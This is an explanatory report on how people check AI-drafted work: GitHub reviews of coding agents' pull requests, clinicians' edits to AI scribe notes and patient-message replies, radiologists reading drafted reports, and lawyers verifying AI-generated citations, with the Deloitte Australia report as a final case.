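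The label made people look longer, especially at complicated code. On a 25-line passage they spent about 15 extra seconds, or 60% more. On six lines with nested conditions they spent about 5 extra seconds, or a third more. For very short passages, the label made almost no difference.

But participants didn't seem to read the labelled code in more detail, although many said in interviews that they reviewed it more thoroughly. Khojah and colleagues measured the length of the jumps the eye makes between resting points, because shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. The jumps were about the same length with and without the label.

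The researchers had planted faults in the files but didn't measure how many of them people found, so the experiment can't show whether the extra time helped. It may have helped, as Khojah and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more faults. The label also came with a prompt, so it's hard to tell whether people slowed down because they distrusted AI or because they had a prompt to compare the code with.

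Of the fourteen participants who used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement and kept looking back and forth between it and the code, seven treated it as documentation that explained the code, and two did both. Treating the prompt as a requirement is better for catching an agent that didn't follow its instructions. Neither approach would catch the refund mistake, because the prompt in that case was incomplete.

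Participants also differed in what they looked for. Twenty said they applied the same criteria to all code, while 12 said they varied them. Of those 12, the ones who trusted AI more tended to check style and consistency, while those who trusted it less checked the logic. Khojah and colleagues note that company policies often require developers to be careful with AI-written code without explaining how, so developers improvise. A team could make its reviews more consistent by agreeing on a list of steps.

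### How often people review agents' pull requests

Public GitHub projects record comments and reviews, so researchers can study far more people than they could in a laboratory. The results seem to conflict. In one study, 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review, while in another, this share had fallen to about 12% by February 2026.

The 61% comes from Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, who examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). They also compared agents' and people's pull requests within the same projects, where the picture was quite different:

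| Recorded review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9% | 34.5% |
| By AI only | 41.0% | 34.7% |
| By people only | 5.7% | 16.5% |
| By both | 24.4% | 14.3% |

In these projects, agents' work was slightly more likely than people's to get some kind of review, but this includes comments by AI reviewers, which were often the only comments. People took part in about 30% of cases, whether an agent or a person had done the work, but they rarely reviewed an agent's work without AI. When an agent had written the code, 26% of people's comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 2% when a person had written the code.

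The lower figure comes from Agarwal and colleagues, who studied developers' opinions and also collected the histories of 2,860 projects. Among merged pull requests written by agents, the share that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026. For pull requests written by people, the share held steady at about 14%.

Much of the gap between 61% and 12% is probably because the figures cover different periods. Duma and colleagues used the AIDev dataset, whose reviews run from about January to July 2025. Agarwal and colleagues' figure was also above 50% in the middle of that year. The 12% figure is from more than six months later.

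The figures also depend on which projects are included. Duma and colleagues' 61% covers every project in their sample with an agent's pull request, while the 29% covers only those that also had people's pull requests in the dataset. In the remaining projects, 74% of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. In some of these projects, one person may be directing an agent with no colleague to ask for a review, although this can't be confirmed from the data. Agarwal and colleagues included only projects with pull requests from both agents and people.

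The way researchers combine projects can change the result even more. Suppose nine projects each merge 10 pull requests by agents and review them all, while a tenth merges 910 and reviews none. Overall, 91% of the pull requests have no review, but the average rate across projects is 10% and the median is 0%. All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The fall to 12% is in the overall rate, which busy projects heavily influence. In the median project, the rate was close to zero throughout.

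Agarwal and colleagues also report that the share of projects merging all of their agents' pull requests without review fell from 34% to 13%. This suggests that the change wasn't limited to a few busy projects. Part of the drop could be arithmetic, though, because a project with only one agent pull request can only score 0% or 100%, and extreme scores become less likely as agents submit more.

The two teams also define review differently. Duma and colleagues count AI reviewers and include pull requests that nobody merged. Counting only reviews involving people would have raised their figure from 61% to 84%. Agarwal and colleagues count only human reviews of merged work, but they accept a review by the developer who ran the agent. The table shows who took part in the average project over their whole study period.

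| People who took part | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Someone other than the author or operator took part in about 25% of agents' pull requests and 48% of people's. Whether agents' work gets less independent review depends on the operator's role. The operator is an independent reviewer if the agent is considered the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is considered a tool. The operator wrote the incomplete prompt for the refund code, so a second person would be more likely to ask when the 14 days begin.

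A review can happen without leaving a trace in any of these records. A maintainer may read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, and a developer may review an agent's code on their own computer before opening the pull request. Duma and colleagues counted pull requests without comments as unreviewed, even if someone had silently approved them. Conversely, a comment such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) counts as a human review even if the commenter read nothing.

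Review rates also varied by type of change. Among projects that merged some work without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' pull requests for tests received no review, compared with 25% of those for bug fixes. They interpret this as projects saving their attention for riskier changes. That is reasonable for a single test, but as the refund example shows, an unreviewed test can make a wrong rule look correct to everyone who relies on it later.

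### Whether reviews become less careful

Reviewers don't necessarily get better with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests by AI agents in the AIDev data. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 between people's first and last tenth of reviews.

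Yu and colleagues think reviewers were getting used to agents' work and checking it less. Approval of people's pull requests fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The median time between opening a pull request and reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this probably reflects longer queues rather than more careful reading.

But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. All the main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, so their results are compatible with habituation but can't confirm it. The results are also compatible with Agarwal and colleagues' finding that more pull requests were getting reviewed, since reviewers can check more of the agents' pull requests while spending less effort on each.

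*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) compared 2,275 merged pull requests by AI agents with the same number by people in popular Python projects. The agents' changes were about as likely to introduce bugs as people's, or less likely, and most of the differences weren't statistically significant.

This doesn't mean review is unnecessary. Merged pull requests are those that projects had decided to keep, and agents mostly got repetitive, well-defined tasks. The study's data end in November 2025, so the comparison doesn't cover newer agents.

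### What developers say they do

Surveys can cover the private checking that GitHub doesn't record. In a survey by the company Sonar, 96% of developers said they don't fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but fewer than half said they review it before committing it, according to ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’*. Sixty-one percent agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, and 38% said reviewing AI code takes more effort than reviewing a colleague's.

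Sonar sells tools for checking code, so it benefits if companies worry about these results. The 96% is also less alarming than it sounds, because few experienced developers would say they fully trust their colleagues' code either. Teams were already reviewing code before AI for that reason.

Sonar surveyed developers about the checks they do before committing code, while the GitHub records show what happens after someone opens a pull request. A developer who checks everything privately and then merges it without comment would therefore look careful in the survey but careless on GitHub. Someone who commits an agent's code unread and leaves the checking to a colleague would show the opposite pattern. That can work if the colleague knows nobody has read the code yet, so it helps to state in the pull request who has checked what.

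## Reviewing clinical notes, patient messages and imaging reports

A physician who doubts a clinical note has to compare it with something else, because they can't run it as a programmer would run a change to a refund page and then look at the payment records. The material available for comparison depends on the kind of document.

An *AI scribe* records a visit and drafts the note for the patient's medical record, or *chart*. The clinician then edits and signs it. Other copilots draft replies to messages that patients send through a *patient portal*, a website where they can also see their test results. In radiology, a copilot can draft the report on an X-ray or scan, and the radiologist corrects the draft.

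| Draft | What the clinician can compare it with | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visit note | Their memory of the visit, and the recording if the clinic keeps it | Memory fades, and a recording leaves out whatever nobody said aloud |
| Reply to a patient | The patient's message and the chart | The clinician has to know which part of the chart matters |
| Imaging report | The image, and any earlier ones | A full check means reading the whole image |

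The last difficulty limits how much time a drafted imaging report can save. A radiologist has to look at every bone to confirm "no fracture", which is most of the work of writing the report. A careful reviewer therefore mainly saves the time spent dictating.

Recordings miss parts of a visit because much of it is silent. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who use an AI scribe. Several now describe aloud what they see so that the scribe can include it. For example, they might mention a rash on the right arm that the patient has only pointed at.

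### Omissions and plausible additions

Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she has had a dry cough for three weeks, that it is worse at night and that she has no fever. She also mentions that she started taking ramipril, a blood pressure drug, last month. The scribe drafts this note:

> Patient reports a dry cough for three months, worse at night, with occasional heartburn. No fever.

The easiest mistake to catch is "three months", because it contradicts something the doctor asked about and probably remembers.

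The heartburn is harder to reject. Nobody mentioned it, but acid reflux is a common cause of coughing at night, so it fits the patient's account, and the doctor may even have been thinking about it. The doctor has to be sure the patient never mentioned it, which is difficult after seeing ten more patients.

The missing ramipril is even harder to catch, because the doctor could check every word of the draft and never think of it. Drugs of this type often cause a dry cough, so a colleague who reads the note next month might treat the patient for reflux and leave her on the drug that is making her cough.

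These mistakes need different checks. Searching the transcript for "heartburn" would quickly expose the added symptom. To catch omissions, the doctor can list the few facts that matter before opening the draft. That list would probably include the new drug, ramipril.

A transcript search can also give false reassurance. Clinicians told Guo and colleagues about drafts that recorded a spouse's transplant history as the patient's, or included a conversation about another patient's chemotherapy that took place after a nurse came into the room. A search would find those words because someone did say them, so the clinician also has to check who said them and about whom.

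Some AI additions are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, an account from a cardiology clinic, describes a scribe that turned the drug name nebivolol into the Dutch for "patient reports no fun". The clinic also caught a draft that advised continuing chemotherapy, although the patient had only described their cancer treatment to the cardiologist. The chemotherapy advice is more dangerous because it reads like something a doctor would write.

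### Time saved on visit notes

The randomised trials found modest time savings. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), a trial led by Paul Lukac at UCLA Health, assigned 238 physicians to spend two months using one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or working as usual. Nabla reduced note-writing time by 9.5% compared with usual care, while DAX had no statistically significant effect.

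UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the average time per note fell by 41 seconds with the Nabla scribe and by 18 seconds in the control group, a difference of 23 seconds. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the scribes may have saved more time per note in those visits.

Afshar and colleagues ran a second trial in which 66 practitioners in two US states started using an AI scribe at different, randomly assigned times. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that practitioners spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on notes with the scribe.

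*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a much larger study without random assignment. It compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted scribes with 6,772 who didn't. Adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, and saw about one extra patient every two weeks. Their work outside normal hours didn't change significantly. Most adopters had chosen to use a scribe, so they may have been the clinicians with the most to gain.

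### Mistakes in visit notes

For a closer look at the drafts themselves, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked physicians at UC Davis to rate drafts from their own visits. The physicians scored each mistake from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. They rated 356 drafts, with these results:

| Kind of mistake | Share of drafts | Share with a severity of 4 or 5 |
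|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Invented information | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

Omissions were the most common type of error, but invented information was more often serious. About 5% of the drafts contained at least one error with a severity of 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

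The true rates could be higher, especially for omissions. Physicians could report only what they noticed, and they rated the drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit. A physician who had forgotten the ramipril would have rated the cough note as error-free. The physicians were also volunteers, using a scribe from mid-2024.

Outside raters have judged AI notes more harshly. In a study led by the Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five simulated visits. Raters who didn't know who had written each note rated the human notes higher for all five visits, according to the University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026). epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) reports a gap of up to 23 points on a 50-point scale. Some recordings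 were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise and a visit in which everyone wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician.

These raters also judged thoroughness and organisation, whereas the UC Davis physicians looked only for mistakes that might cause harm. The comparison used unedited drafts, so it measures how much work scribes leave for the reviewer, not the quality of the final notes that clinicians sign.

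Even when few sentences contain errors, many notes can. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from generated clinical notes, in which 1.47% contained invented information. If mistakes were independent, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one such sentence. Clinicians judged that 44% of the inventions could affect diagnosis or treatment.

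### What clinicians change

Clinicians edit drafts for many reasons, so an edit does not necessarily show careful review. In the UC Davis pilot, they changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 15% of drafts unedited. Individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in the 21 drafts with editing data, more than any other specialty.

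The UC Irvine team that conducted the interviews also compared drafts with final versions, analysing 713 edits in 200 notes (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*). Of these edits, 40% involved orders, tests and procedures, 30% involved symptoms and 27% involved medications. Clinicians removed symptoms with no apparent basis in the visit and softened claims, for instance changing "due to" to "likely due to".

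In the interviews, clinicians said that drafts often left out which symptoms the patient had denied. They described adding these denials, which help rule out other diagnoses. One neurosurgeon made sure that notes recorded how many weeks of physical therapy a patient had tried, because insurers require this before they approve an operation.

A doctor can therefore rewrite half of the cough note in their own style and still leave in the mention of heartburn. Guo and colleagues examined what clinicians changed but didn't check whether the final notes were correct, so their study doesn't measure how many errors the clinicians missed.

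### Replies to patients

A simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025) did measure missed mistakes. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained planted mistakes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them:

- a misspelled drug name
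- outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts, even though the mistakes were in their own field. At least 13 physicians missed each faulty draft, and only one corrected all four.

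Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each mistake, at least a fifth of the physicians must have edited the draft and still left the mistake in. A physician can check that a reply sounds right without considering what could be wrong with the patient. The ketoacidosis draft was a reasonable reply about a stomach bug, so the best way to catch the mistake was to form a diagnosis from the parent's message before reading the draft.

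Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

The study was small, and physicians may take less care when no real patient is involved. No group wrote replies from scratch, so the study can't show how many physicians would have missed the ketoacidosis without a draft. The results are good evidence that reviewing drafts is an unreliable safeguard, but not that drafts make replies worse.

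Results from live pilots differ from those of the simulation. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* finds that clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they did use. Some of the difference may arise because clinicians in a live pilot can ignore an unhelpful draft, whereas the simulation gave them one for every message.

Time savings on messages were inconsistent. Researchers at NYU found that clinicians replied about 20 seconds, or 7%, faster with AI drafts, but reviewing and editing the drafts might offset this, according to TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*. A later study of 146,000 conversations suggests that editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply. A researcher on the study says AI can "sound like a doctor but not think like one," according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can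 Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026).

### Imaging reports

Imaging seems to offer the best conditions for review because the radiologist has the original images on the screen. The radiologist may still miss errors, however, if the draft influences how they read those images.

The mammography experiment mentioned earlier, by Dratsch and colleagues, shows how strong this influence can be. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested scores for how suspicious each image looked. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, gives the results by experience:

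| Experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The researchers simulated the AI product and made it wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't predict error rates in practice. They also concern a single score rather than a drafted report, which can leave out a finding, such as a small nodule in a lung with pneumonia. Checking the draft sentence by sentence won't reveal the omission.

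It therefore makes sense for radiologists to read the image and note their own findings before opening the draft. This gives up some of the potential time saving, but it lets them use the draft as a second opinion. It is also uncertain whether imaging AI in general saves time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the evidence on workload as very low certainty and cites a study in which software that flags possible abnormalities increased workload.

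### Deliberately wrong diagnostic advice

Training might help clinicians resist wrong suggestions. In the randomised trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. The physicians had all completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

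Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The adjusted difference for choosing the right top diagnosis was 18.3 points.

These averages cover all six cases. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, the reasoning score on those three fell by about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice may have been even larger.

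The trial's main limitation is that its comparison group received correct AI advice instead of no AI. When physicians received flawed advice on a case, they saw a wrong answer and also went without the help of correct advice. The trial can't separate these effects, so it doesn't show that bad advice is worse than no advice. It was also small and used written cases, with a much higher error rate than most physicians would expect.

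*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI advice reduced diagnostic accuracy well below the participants' baseline. Correct advice improved accuracy a great deal, so the overall effect depends on how often the advice is right.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomised study, also reported a sign of overreliance. The copilot spoke its suggestions during the consultation, while physicians were still forming their own ideas.

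### Lower workload or routine sign-off?

The case for drafted notes rests more on clinicians' well-being than on time saved. Afshar and colleagues found less work exhaustion with scribes, and the UCLA trial found modest improvements in burnout scores with both products, even though only one saved time. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports that the share of clinicians with burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, but this was a quality improvement study of 263 clinicians, not a randomised trial. Rebecca Mishuris, who co-wrote the study by Rotenstein and colleagues, says in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that the time saved is unlikely to fully explain changes in burnout. Clinicians may find it less tiring to talk to a patient without typing.

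Supporters can also point to the lack of obvious harm. The UCLA physicians reported one mild safety event in roughly 15,000 visits with a scribe. Afshar and colleagues found that note quality stayed high, with average ratings between 3.97 and 4.99 out of 5. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

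Clinicians already check less than the guidance assumes. According to *Regulating the drafting fiction*, official documents on scribes treat the clinician's verification as the main safeguard, although they define it in different ways. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a 2026 survey of clinicians, respondents reported verifying 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more verified less, while those who had seen them make mistakes verified more. The survey can't show whether clinicians were sensibly skipping low-risk passages or had become complacent.

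Thorough review could also use up much of the time saved. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That is about as long as the UCLA physicians spent writing a whole note before the trial, although the notes and settings differed.

Suppose a scribe saves a minute per note, or about 17 hours over 1,000 notes. At the UC Davis rate, about 53 of those drafts would contain a potentially serious mistake. If the physician corrected 90% of these drafts, about five would enter patients' records uncorrected. Notes written from memory at the end of the day surely contain some serious mistakes too, so whether the scribe is worthwhile depends on how many the physician would have made without it.

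The UCLA trial asked physicians how often they saw inaccuracies, so it didn't count the mistakes they missed. Rotenstein and colleagues measured time, visits and revenue, but not accuracy. Neither study followed patients to see whether their diagnoses, treatment or health changed. A two-month trial would also probably miss harm that appears a year later, when another doctor reads in the note about a symptom the patient never had.

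The reduction in exhaustion may be reason enough to use AI scribes for routine visits. But the lack of reported harm is weak evidence that signed notes are safe, because the reports come from the same people who would have missed the mistakes.

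## Reviewing legal filings and client reports

A lawyer checking a draft can open each court decision it cites and read what the judge wrote, while a doctor may have to remember whether a patient mentioned heartburn. The lawyer's opponents also gain from finding mistakes, and often find them. Even so, courts keep receiving filings that cite decisions that don't exist.

### Five questions about a citation

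Lawyers cite earlier decisions, or *authorities*, to show that the law supports their argument. A reviewer can check each citation in a draft with five questions:

1. Does the case exist?
2. Does the quotation match the decision word for word?
3. Does the case support the point?
4. Is it still good law?
5. Does the draft leave out contrary authority?

The first question takes a minute or two to answer and needs almost no legal training. The reviewer looks up the citation in a legal database and must check that both the name and the number match. In 2025, a London housing claim cited a case called *El Gendi* with a real reference number, but that number belongs to a case about a charity's business rates, according to the judgment in High Court of Justice's *Frederick Ayinde, R (on the application of) v London Borough of Haringey* (2025).

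A failed search doesn't prove that a case is fake, because free databases have gaps. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested AI citation checkers on excerpts from legal briefs. CourtListener, a free US database, returned nothing for 132 of the correct citations, and one AI model flagged about two-thirds of these as fake. The reviewer should try a second source before deleting a citation.

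Answering the second question is also mechanical once the reviewer has the full text. Searching it for the quoted words will reveal small changes a reader wouldn't notice, such as "exclusions" where the judge wrote "carve-outs".

The third question requires someone to read the case. Suppose a leak has ruined a tenant's furniture, and the tenant never reported the leak in writing. A copilot drafts this argument, citing a case made up for this example:

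> A landlord who knows of a defect is liable even without written notice. The court said in *Marsh v. Calder Homes* that "knowledge of the defect makes written notice unnecessary."

The reviewer finds *Marsh* under the right name and number, and the quotation on the right page, word for word. But the paragraph containing it begins "The tenant submits that". The judge is summarising the tenant's argument, and rejects it two paragraphs later because the lease required written notice, so the draft has cited a case that helps the landlord.

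That mistake is clear once someone reads the page, but whether a case supports an argument is often debatable. If the judge had accepted the tenant's argument because the landlord had personally seen the leak, *Marsh* might not help a client whose landlord had only heard about one from a neighbour. A database search can't settle which facts the decision depended on, so a lawyer has to decide.

To check whether a decision still stands, lawyers use a *citator*, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened it. The lookup is quick for those who pay for a subscription, but a later court may have rejected only part of the decision, so someone has to work out whether the filing relies on that part.

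The fifth question is the hardest because the draft gives the reviewer nothing to look up, so they have to search for the legal issue independently. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Catching these errors takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

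### How often invented material reaches court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). When it held about 1,600 cases from 35 countries, 1,116 were from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia, according to a June AFP story, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). American court records are easier to search, so the ranking partly reflects how easily Charlotin can find cases in each country.

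Most cases involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries in October and found 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026.

An entry doesn't always mean a punishment. Vaquill found a professional sanction in only 116 of the 587 lawyers' entries. Where a lawyer's case involved a payment, the median was $3,000, although one reached about $110,000. (These amounts include the other side's legal fees as well as penalties.)

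The number of cases may now be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the drop largely to better AI models and tools, but delays in adding cases to the database could also explain some of it. By Robert's figures, about 940 cases date from before 2026, yet the database had only 712 at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin has therefore probably added more than 200 older decisions since then, and the counts for recent quarters may rise in the same way.

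Models haven't steadily improved at avoiding fake citations. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of ChatGPT models the same 92 legal drafting requests. About 25% of the citations from early models were fake, compared with 1.2% from the best 2024 model and 6.6% from GPT-5.1, released in late 2025. At 6.6%, a brief with 20 citations would have about a 74% chance of containing at least one fake, if the errors were independent.

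Charlotin himself doesn't think there are that many cases, "all things considered." He may be right, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers draft with AI, so we can't calculate a failure rate from the database. It probably also overrepresents citations to nonexistent cases, which opponents can easily expose. A misleading account of a real case looks much more like ordinary legal argument. Fewer entries could therefore mean that lawyers are filing better work, or that the remaining mistakes are harder to spot.

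### What courts and professional bodies require

In the *Ayinde* case, a homeless man wanted the local council to house him while it reviewed its decision about him. His barrister, who was still in training, cited five cases that didn't exist. The filing also stated that the law "requires" councils to provide housing during a review, when the statute uses the word "may".

The council's solicitor couldn't find the cases and asked for copies. The barrister drafted a reply dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors", and the law centre handling the claim sent it. A judge ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay £2,000 each. The law centre had never routinely checked barristers' citations, because it hadn't occurred to the staff involved that a barrister would cite nonexistent cases. The barrister denied using AI to research the case, and the court didn't establish where the citations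 came from.

The High Court then said that lawyers in England and Wales who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before advising a client or addressing a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Courts can respond to false citations with anything from a costs order to a referral to the police, and the judges warned that public criticism alone will rarely be enough.

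A Delaware case shows what can happen when a lawyer corrects invented quotations without checking whether the cited cases support the argument. In January 2026, defendants in a dispute over legal fees pointed out invented citations and quotations in the plaintiffs' brief. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using AI to revise the brief and filed a correction the next day. According to the judge in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false accounts of the cases. It still cited one decision for the idea that fiduciaries (people who must act in others' interests) almost always have a financial stake in the organisations they serve. That decision is about using a company's money for personal benefit and doesn't contain the idea.

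Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without checking it himself. Will ruled that lawyers can't delegate this duty and ordered him to pay $2,500. The firm avoided a penalty because it had a policy on AI and had trained more than 200 employees.

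The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in 2024, is more flexible about how much to check. According to Vaquill, the amount of checking depends on which AI tool the lawyer uses and for what. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) explains that the opinion allows less checking if earlier testing of the tool gives the lawyer a "reasonable basis for relying on its results," and points out that a lawyer who can't run such a test has no basis for checking less.

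If a firm tries a tool on 50 old contracts and finds no mistakes in its summaries, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, because a tool with that rate would produce 50 summaries without a mistake about one time in 20. The result also applies only to summarizing contracts, and the firm would need to repeat the test when the developer updates the model.

### Does checking cancel the saving?

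Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that the net value of AI to lawyers is often negligible, because greater efficiency brings a correspondingly greater need to check its output by hand. Yuvaraj's reasons are that AI makes things up and doesn't reveal how it reached an answer, and that lawyers owe the court a duty of honesty under which no number of false statements is acceptable. In a later commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis.

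*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, a critique published in Slaw, argues that lawyers already verify everything, including junior colleagues' memos and expert reports. It argues that editing and checking a decent first draft is faster than writing one, and that lawyers who research with a general chatbot have picked the wrong tool. It also claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite, so AI has exposed an old problem.

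A practitioner objects in the comments that AI creates a new kind of checking, because a lawyer can spend a long time looking for a case that doesn't exist. Specialist legal research tools don't fully solve this. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though they may have improved since.

Neither Yuvaraj nor the critique reports how long lawyers take to do the same research with and without AI. The cost model helps show what their disagreement depends on. The example below uses invented times for a legal argument that relies on ten cases.

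| Task | By hand | With a copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cases, or prompt the copilot | 2 h | 15 min |
| Confirm that the cases exist | – | 20 min |
| Read the cases | 2 h 30 min | 2 h 30 min |
| Look for reversals and contrary cases | 1 h | 1 h |
| Write or edit the argument | 2 h 30 min | 1 h |
| Total | 8 h | 5 h 5 min |

The copilot saves almost three hours here, even though the lawyer checks everything. The lawyer would have done most of that reading anyway, so the critique is right that not all of the checking should count as time added by AI.

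But if each invented or unsuitable case takes 45 minutes to replace, the saving falls to about 1 hour 25 minutes with two bad cases out of ten and disappears with four. Yuvaraj's conclusion therefore holds only if the tool is unreliable.

The saving also shrinks if the copilot cites more cases. Liu and colleagues found that newer models put more citations in each document and chose less well-known cases. If the copilot cites 20 cases instead of 10, the extra reading and lookups take 2 hours 50 minutes and use up nearly the whole saving, unless the lawyer cuts some of the cases. This is the best support for the paradox, because the copilot drafts faster but creates more to check.

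Lawyers who don't normally read the cases they cite would take 5 hours 30 minutes to do the work by hand. A properly checked AI draft saves them only 25 minutes, and a single bad case makes it slower than working by hand. Much of the extra time goes on reading they should have been doing already, though they might reasonably feel that checking has cancelled the benefit of AI.

The paradox applies most clearly to legal research. A routine letter that cites no cases has much less to check, so checking offsets less of the time saved on drafting.

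### The Deloitte Australia report

Client reports can fail in the same ways as court filings, but no opposing lawyer checks their references. In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the system that automates penalties for jobseekers. Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI* (2025) names Christopher Rudge as the academic who identified the errors in the finished report. The department heard about them from a journalist in August 2025.

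Official letters released by the department, including those from its deputy secretary, Rishniw (2025), list the main problems:

- Deloitte cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, one of them on five different pages. She confirmed that neither exists.
- An article it attributed to Carolyn Adams doesn't appear to exist either.
- It cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title, in support of a principle of system design. The journalist pointed out that the article actually argues against excessive conditions on welfare.

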